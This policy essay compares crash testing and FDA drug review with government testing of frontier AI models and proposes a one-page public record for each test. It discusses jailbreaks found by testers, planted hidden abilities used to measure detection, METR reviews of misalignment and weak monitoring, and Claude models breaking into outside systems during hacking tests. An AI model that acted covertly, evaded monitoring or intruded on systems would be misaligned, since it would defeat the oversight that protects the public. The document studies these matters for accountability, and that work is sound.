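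Manufacturers sometimes improve only what the testers measure. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Only three of the first 11 cars were rated "good" or "acceptable", the top two ratings. Manufacturers strengthened their designs, and many later models earned "good". In 2016 the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all done well on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a "good" rating. The published driver's-side test had led to better protection for drivers, but the IIHS had to test the other side to find out that passengers didn't always get the same protection.

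The ratings' influence on buyers is less certain. Sjaanie Koppel and colleagues surveyed new-car buyers in Sweden and Spain for *How important is vehicle safety in the new vehicle purchase process?* (2008). The buyers ranked safety factors such as Euro NCAP ratings above price and reliability. But people may exaggerate how much they care about safety when researchers ask, and most of the buyers associated a safe car with particular safety features rather than good crash-test results. Ratings can still protect people who never read them if manufacturers expect a bad result to reduce sales.

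### Drug approval in the United States

Unlike Euro NCAP, the FDA can keep a product off the market. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the agency's influence comes from both this legal power and its reputation with doctors, scientists, companies, politicians and the public. These audiences judge the agency on different things. Scientists might care most about its technical skill, for example, while patients want to know that it will protect them.

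The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide did more for its reputation than any approval. In 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly asked for better evidence that it was safe. While she waited, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected around 10,000 children worldwide. The Washington Post told her story in July 1962, and in October Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

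Carpenter also showed that an agency's concern for its reputation can distort its decisions. Officials have more to fear from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a useful one, because the victims of a harmful drug are easier to identify. They may also be slow to act against a drug they approved themselves, since this means admitting a mistake. In 2004 Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA had approved five years earlier, after a trial found it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA safety scientist, David Graham, told the Senate that the agency could not protect the country from another such case. In 2007 Congress gave the agency stronger powers over drugs already on sale.

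Outsiders can check much of the FDA's work. When the agency approves a new drug, it publishes its scientists' reviews of the evidence, with trade secrets removed. Erick Turner and colleagues used such reviews in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008) to compare the FDA's assessments of 74 trials with what had appeared in medical journals.

| FDA's assessment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
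|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA counted only 51%. The FDA's reviewers had seen the unfavourable trials, and everyone else could eventually learn about them from the published reviews.

The FDA also asks committees of outside experts for advice on some drugs, usually at public meetings. In November 2020 it asked one committee whether a single favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, and three members resigned. The public meeting gave doctors and insurers a reason to look at the evidence themselves, though it did not make the decision more popular.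 Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, later refused in most cases to pay for the drug outside clinical trials.

For decades the FDA kept most of its rejection letters secret, so investors and patients usually learned about a rejection from the company. In a 2015 BMJ study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' announcements. The announcements included only 14% of the FDA's statements about problems with the applications. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of those companies mentioned this.

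In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 for drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It still removes confidential commercial information. No published study appears to have measured whether publishing the letters has increased trust in the FDA, but companies can no longer expect to be the only source of information about a rejection.

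### How far the comparison with AI testing goes

Car and drug regulators can learn from what happens to large numbers of people after a product goes on sale, while AI testers mostly have to infer danger from what a model does in a test.

| | Cars | Drugs | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | Forces that predict injury | Illness, recovery and death in patients | Success at tasks that could contribute to harm |
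| Legal powers | Safety regulators can order recalls; ratings bodies have no such power | The FDA can refuse approval | UK AISI can't block a release; American officials have used export controls |
| Evidence from real use | Many comparable crashes | Reports of side effects and further trials | A few incidents that are hard to compare |
| Main risk of publishing details | Manufacturers design for the test | Competitors learn trade secrets | Developers train on the test, or attackers learn from it |

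BSE is a closer parallel to AI than cars or drugs are. Officials faced a danger to people that nobody could measure, and because the disease took years to develop, the lack of human cases in the early 1990s was weak evidence of safety. They could still have told people what they didn't know. AI institutes can do this however poor their tests are, and it matters more when the tests are worse. Ministers and companies can cite UK AISI's tests without its caveats, much as ministers quoted Southwood without his warning. Reassurance could also make a company's staff less careful about monitoring a model, as it did with the people enforcing the BSE rules.

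The 737 MAX case shows the danger of testers not being told what a developer knows. UK AISI does its own testing, so it depends less on developers' employees than the FAA did on Boeing's. But a company may have worrying results from its own tests that the institute has no legal power to demand. The case also shows the value of letting a second government do its own checks, which the White House reportedly prevented for a few weeks in autumn 2026.

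Lurie's study is a reason to be wary when only the company describes what a government tester found, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the institutes' work. Lurie and his colleagues could publish totals without publishing the FDA's rejection letters, which were mostly confidential at the time. UK AISI could likewise publish totals comparing its own reports with the companies' accounts, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

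A star rating for AI would be much less useful than one for cars. Euro NCAP's stars are informative because researchers have compared them with road deaths and injuries, and nobody has data on enough comparable AI incidents to do the same. A car built to pass a published crash test usually also protects people in similar real crashes, but a model trained on published test questions may be no safer. AI testers can still use the method behind the IIHS's discovery about passengers, which is to change a test and see whether an improvement extends beyond the original version.

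UK AISI can't build its reputation the way the FDA did after thalidomide, because it has no power to refuse a dangerous product. It can earn respect by finding flaws that companies missed, though people will hear about them only if someone publishes them. It also never approves models, so unlike the FDA, it can report a danger later without having to admit a mistaken approval.

AI testers also have much less time than drug reviewers. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, while Anthropic's two autumn 2026 releases of Fable and Mythos were about ten weeks apart. Even ten months may not prevent rushed decisions. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later,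 though FDA staff disputed the data. AI testers often work towards a launch date chosen by the company, but nobody has the records to run a similar study on AI models.

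## What would have to be made public for reassurance to be earned?

Researchers could study rushed drug approvals because the FDA's deadlines, its decisions and later safety problems were on record. To let outsiders judge an AI test in the same way, the institute and the company would have to publish eight things:

- the terms of access and who paid
- the version tested and the time allowed
- the methods, and how often they catch a known problem
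- the findings, including unwelcome ones
- the company's response
- any disagreement that remains
- what the institute or company withheld, and why
- later corrections

Most of this would fit on one page and would be of little use to an attacker. If publishing an item could do harm, the institute can usually publish a summary instead or wait until the danger has passed.

### Access, payment and time

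Readers who know the access terms can check whether the company could edit, delay or veto the tester's report, and whether the tester had money at stake. METR covers much of this in a few lines of *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they measure a model's use. METR also marks each evaluation as a "partnership" or as having "no company involvement". Of the 15 it lists, 12 were partnerships, including every evaluation of an American model, and the other three were of Chinese models.

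A full contract might reveal security arrangements or prices. An institute could publish only the clauses on payment, editing and vetoes.

Readers also need to know how much access the testers had. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes three levels. With black-box access, testers see only the model's answers. Grey-box access shows them some of its internal workings, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the company's documents. Finding no flaws is more reassuring if the testers had white-box access, but such access also makes them a target for spies. The report lists seven security risks, including stolen login details and access that continues after a test ends. An institute could reduce these risks by waiting to publish the level of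 access until the company has closed the testers' accounts.

The model version and test dates show whether testers had the model that people now use and how long they had it. Before a launch, this information could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. METR (2026) tells only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, and those researchers use codenames for them. Once a model is on sale, publishing the dates is usually harmless. But companies keep some models for their own staff and never sell them. An institute could report on those under a codename after a fixed period, such as six months.

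### Methods and findings

A description of the methods lets other experts judge whether a test could have found the danger. An institute has to keep the exact questions secret while it is using them, but it can publish the number and kinds of tasks, with a few examples. It can then release the full set when it retires the test.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's report on the incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Cotra believes a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as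 she could.

Without a settled list of unsafe models, an institute could estimate its detection rate by planting problems. One team would weaken a model's safeguards or train it to hide an ability, and another team would test the model without knowing what to look for. If the testers found 12 of 20 planted problems, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Finding 60 of 100 would narrow the range to between 50% and 69%. Planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones, so this estimate may be too high. Publishing the overall rate would do little harm, but publishing a list of the problems testers missed would show attackers where to look.

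The findings are the most useful thing to publish and often the most dangerous. Software security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days. In 2025 it also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, without describing the flaw.

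An AI institute could treat a jailbreak the same way. The method works less well for a dangerous ability, such as skill at designing toxins, because the company may have no way to remove the ability and the details may be just as dangerous 90 days later. In that case, the institute could publish its conclusion and let reviewers with security clearance examine the evidence.

Readers should then learn what the company did about each finding and whether the testers checked the fix. A count of the problems the company fixed, partly fixed and left alone would not help attackers get round a new safeguard, though a detailed description of the safeguard could.

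Sometimes a company responds by rewriting the document a tester criticised. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February 2026 report about AI automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published one review of the original and another that accounted for the expected changes. It advised people to read the review of the original. If METR had published only the other review, readers would not have known how weak the original case was.

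### Disagreements, omissions and corrections

A public summary can be accurate and still hide how close a judgement was. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible" the company had passed that figure. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

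In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers who learn of such a disagreement can see which part of the company's case is in doubt.

The testers may also disagree. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Publishing a split like this could put individual staff under pressure, which an institute can avoid by describing the views without naming who held them.

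METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how an evaluator can be open about omissions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the assessment and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also quoted Anthropic's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing that information protects Anthropic's business, so a reader might give this reason less weight than a fear of helping terrorists. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast might also see it as a safety reason.

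METR wrote that some of the redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. An institute in that position could name only the broad subject of the missing material and say whether it would make a reader more or less worried.

Corrections are rarely dangerous to publish, and they show whether people kept looking after they announced a result. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them.

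Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. Readers learned that the first count was wrong and that preparing for an outside review had exposed the mistake. Corrections often reach fewer people than the original claim, so an institute should publish the correction on the same page as the claim and leave the old figure visible.

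### How outsiders can check secret evidence

Some evidence has to stay secret, but people outside the institute can still examine it. In 2016 the British lawyer David Anderson reviewed the mass surveillance powers that ministers wanted for the intelligence agencies. He and three colleagues with security clearance studied secret material and questioned the agencies. His published report found a proven need for three of the four powers, but said the case for the fourth, large-scale hacking of devices, was not yet proven. His partial disagreement gave readers some evidence that he was not just repeating what the agencies had told him. A reviewer of AI tests would need the same access and freedom, and enough technical skill to notice a badly designed test.

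Legislators can also read secret evidence. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines classified material and publishes reports with asterisks marking the redactions. Its members are accountable to the public in a way that appointed experts are not. But few politicians could find a mistake in a hacking evaluation, and a government can delay the publication of their work. The committee sent its report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

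An auditor of redactions has the narrower job of comparing the full report with the public one and judging whether the omissions mislead. METR could do this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) because Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In a March 2026 review of a later sabotage report, METR (2026) listed separately the public and non-public evidence it had used, so readers could tell which parts they could check themselves. An auditor who only compares documents won't discover anything the full version also leaves out.

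A second institute could find such gaps by running its own tests on the model. If two institutes each caught 60% of unsafe models, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. The real figure would probably be lower, because institutes often share software and assumptions and so tend to miss the same things. The second institute would also need access to the model, which a company or government might refuse.

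### What METR did with evidence the public could not see

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August Risk Report is the best example so far of an evaluator telling the public how secret evidence changed its mind. The review dealt with misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. It also argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, and that the company was very unlikely to have missed a severe form that affected a model's behaviour everywhere. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the report argued, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent it in most of the situations Anthropic considered.

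Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. They read the internal version, which contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the risk from the company's models had indeed been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

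METR told the public this without revealing the examples. Someone who had read only Anthropic's version might have relied too much on its monitoring. Readers of the review could see which step of the argument to doubt and how long the reassurance might last. Good monitoring could keep protecting people as models improved, but a risk that is low because models aren't capable enough may rise with the next release.

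METR stated the limits of its review at the start. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal report, so METR could consider only the examples that Anthropic had included. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the examples.

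Anthropic has since offered more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, the company said it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. According to Brinsa, METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics for the November assessment, and interviewed researchers. They had seen far more than the October reviewers, but Anthropic let them publish much less of what had persuaded them, so the public had to take more of their better-informed judgement on trust.

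METR is a private non-profit, and companies can stop inviting it. A state institute that wanted to do the same would first need access agreements that gave the company no veto. The agreements would have to let the institute report whether the company had removed anything, whether the removal mattered and whether the missing evidence was worrying. METR's terms in November explicitly gave it the first two of these rights.

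A state institute's own government could also order it to stay silent, as American officials reportedly did in June 2026. British officials who reveal secret material without permission can commit a crime. A law could give the institute's director the final decision on publishing such statements, with a narrow exception for national security, and a security-cleared reviewer could check how officials used that exception. The institute would also need enough money to buy its own computing, so that it didn't depend on free credits from the companies it tests.

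### One test, reported in two ways

Suppose an invented company, Northmoor, releases a model called Alder 4 on 14 May. Its announcement states that the national AI institute tested Alder 4 before launch and that the institute's feedback helped to strengthen the safeguards. Companies often report government tests in roughly this way. A one-page record of the same test might look like this:

| Item | Public record |
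|---|---|
| Access and payment | Voluntary agreement. Northmoor gave free use of the model and paid nothing else. It could ask for redactions but could not veto the record. |
| Version and time | The institute had the 20 April version for nine working days, with and without safeguards. Northmoor trained the model further before launch. The institute spent one day on the final version. |
| Methods | 60 hacking tasks, a set of biology questions and 200 hours of attempts to break the safeguards. In a blind trial, the same team found 12 of 20 planted weaknesses. |
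| Findings | Without safeguards, Alder 4 solved 31 hacking tasks. The previous model solved 22. Testers found two general jailbreaks, after 38 and 71 hours. |
| Company's response | Northmoor blocked the first jailbreak, and the institute confirmed this. The second used to work in eight of ten attempts and now works in three of ten. |
| Disagreement | The institute wanted Northmoor to block the second jailbreak before launch. Northmoor thought its monitoring would catch anyone who used it. |
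| Withheld | The text of the jailbreaks and all biology results, to avoid helping attackers. A cleared reviewer read both and thought the biology results would make a reader somewhat more worried. |
| Corrections | 3 July: the institute found a scoring error. Alder 4 solved 34 hacking tasks, not 31. |

Northmoor's announcement is accurate. It would be equally accurate if the testers had found 20 jailbreaks and the company had blocked one.

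With the full record, other experts can join the argument about the second jailbreak. If each attempt has a 30% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Northmoor's position therefore depends on whether its monitoring would catch the attacker before an attempt succeeds, and the institute did not test the monitoring. A non-technical reader can see that the institute wanted a repair before launch and didn't get it. She might reasonably keep using Alder 4 for her tax return while wanting someone in authority to ask Northmoor about its monitoring.

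### Lost access and bad news

Companies might stop cooperating with an institute that published such records. The worry is reasonable, although UK AISI has published several unwelcome findings without any known loss of cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the organisation depends on good relationships with companies. For that reason, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", challenged relatively few redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers can take these concessions into account because it disclosed them.

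An institute could reduce the problem by agreeing what the record will contain before a test begins and using the same form for every company. A company would then know what it was accepting, and the institute would not have to negotiate over each embarrassing result. The institute could also publish a list of the companies that had declined, so that none could withdraw unnoticed. Some companies might still refuse. If one in ten did, the public would gain records for nine models, but officials would lose their private warning about the tenth. A government that valued those warnings highly could try to keep them by requiring access by law.

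The other objection is that bad news would lower trust in AI. Sometimes it should lower trust. Experiments on openness found small, mixed effects, which give little reason to expect trust to collapse.

More seriously, openness can make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it looked again. A company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report and might seem safer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several other admissions in the August report, including a case of unrestricted agents having unmonitored access to sensitive resources. If only one company publishes such things, readers can't tell whether it has more problems than other companies or is more candid about them. They need the same record from every company, with a description of how thoroughly each one searched, because finding four incidents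 in 481 million transcripts isn't comparable to finding none in 1,000.

### Who could act on a finding

A published warning protects people only if somebody can act on it. Customers can choose another product, which helps when the danger is to them. But the victims of a cyberattack or a weapon built with a model's help may never have used the model. A hospital can't protect itself from a cyberattack carried out with Alder 4's help by buying a different chatbot. Someone with authority over Northmoor would have to make it block the second jailbreak, delay the launch or limit who could use the model.

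The main American proposals combine publication and power in different ways. The table also includes California's SB 53, which is already law, and RUSI's framework, which is meant for companies and private testers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence it adds | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Proposal | Public criteria for early access; a second opinion on secret tests, for officials | Federal agencies |
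| SB 53 | Law in California | Companies' safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, for the public | The state can fine companies that break the rules |
| RUSI framework | Proposal | A shared vocabulary for the access testers receive | Nobody new |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Government evaluations | A new federal regulator could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | An official decision on each advanced model | The regulator would have to approve a release |
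| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Findings by government evaluators inside companies | The regulator could block a model; injured people could sue |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies a weakness in Executive Order 14409. The director of the NSA both sets the classified standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model early. The public would learn which organisations qualified and why, but not how any model had performed.

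SB 53 requires more publication. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. They report serious incidents to the state confidentially, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymous summaries. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe this as trusting companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence while public bodies check their claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and ensure that the government receives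 enough information about serious incidents. Without independent checks, the law mostly gives the public the companies' own accounts.

Hurel and colleagues want developers and testers to agree on standard levels of access and security controls for each level. This would make the first two lines of the Alder 4 record easier to compare with other tests. But their project had Google's support, and they deliberately left government regulators out of its scope. The European Union already gives its AI Office powers to demand information and evaluate models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts these powers, published in the EU's AI Act, with the classified threshold in the American order. Companies and citizens can see what officials may do when their powers are published, even if the results stay secret.

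The three federal proposals would do the most to give someone the power to act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the public would have no fixed requirement to judge the regulator's decisions against. Under the MONITOR Act, every release of an advanced model would carry an official approval, which the existing institutes have always refused to give. An approval without published reasons would show only that the regulator was satisfied, as the FAA was when it certified the 737 MAX. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties, and the resulting lawsuits could make company documents public.

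None of the three would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's disclosure rules could remain in force. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have displaced so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill at all.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic kept releasing its leading models every ten weeks, as it did in autumn 2026, it would bring out seven or eight more in that time.
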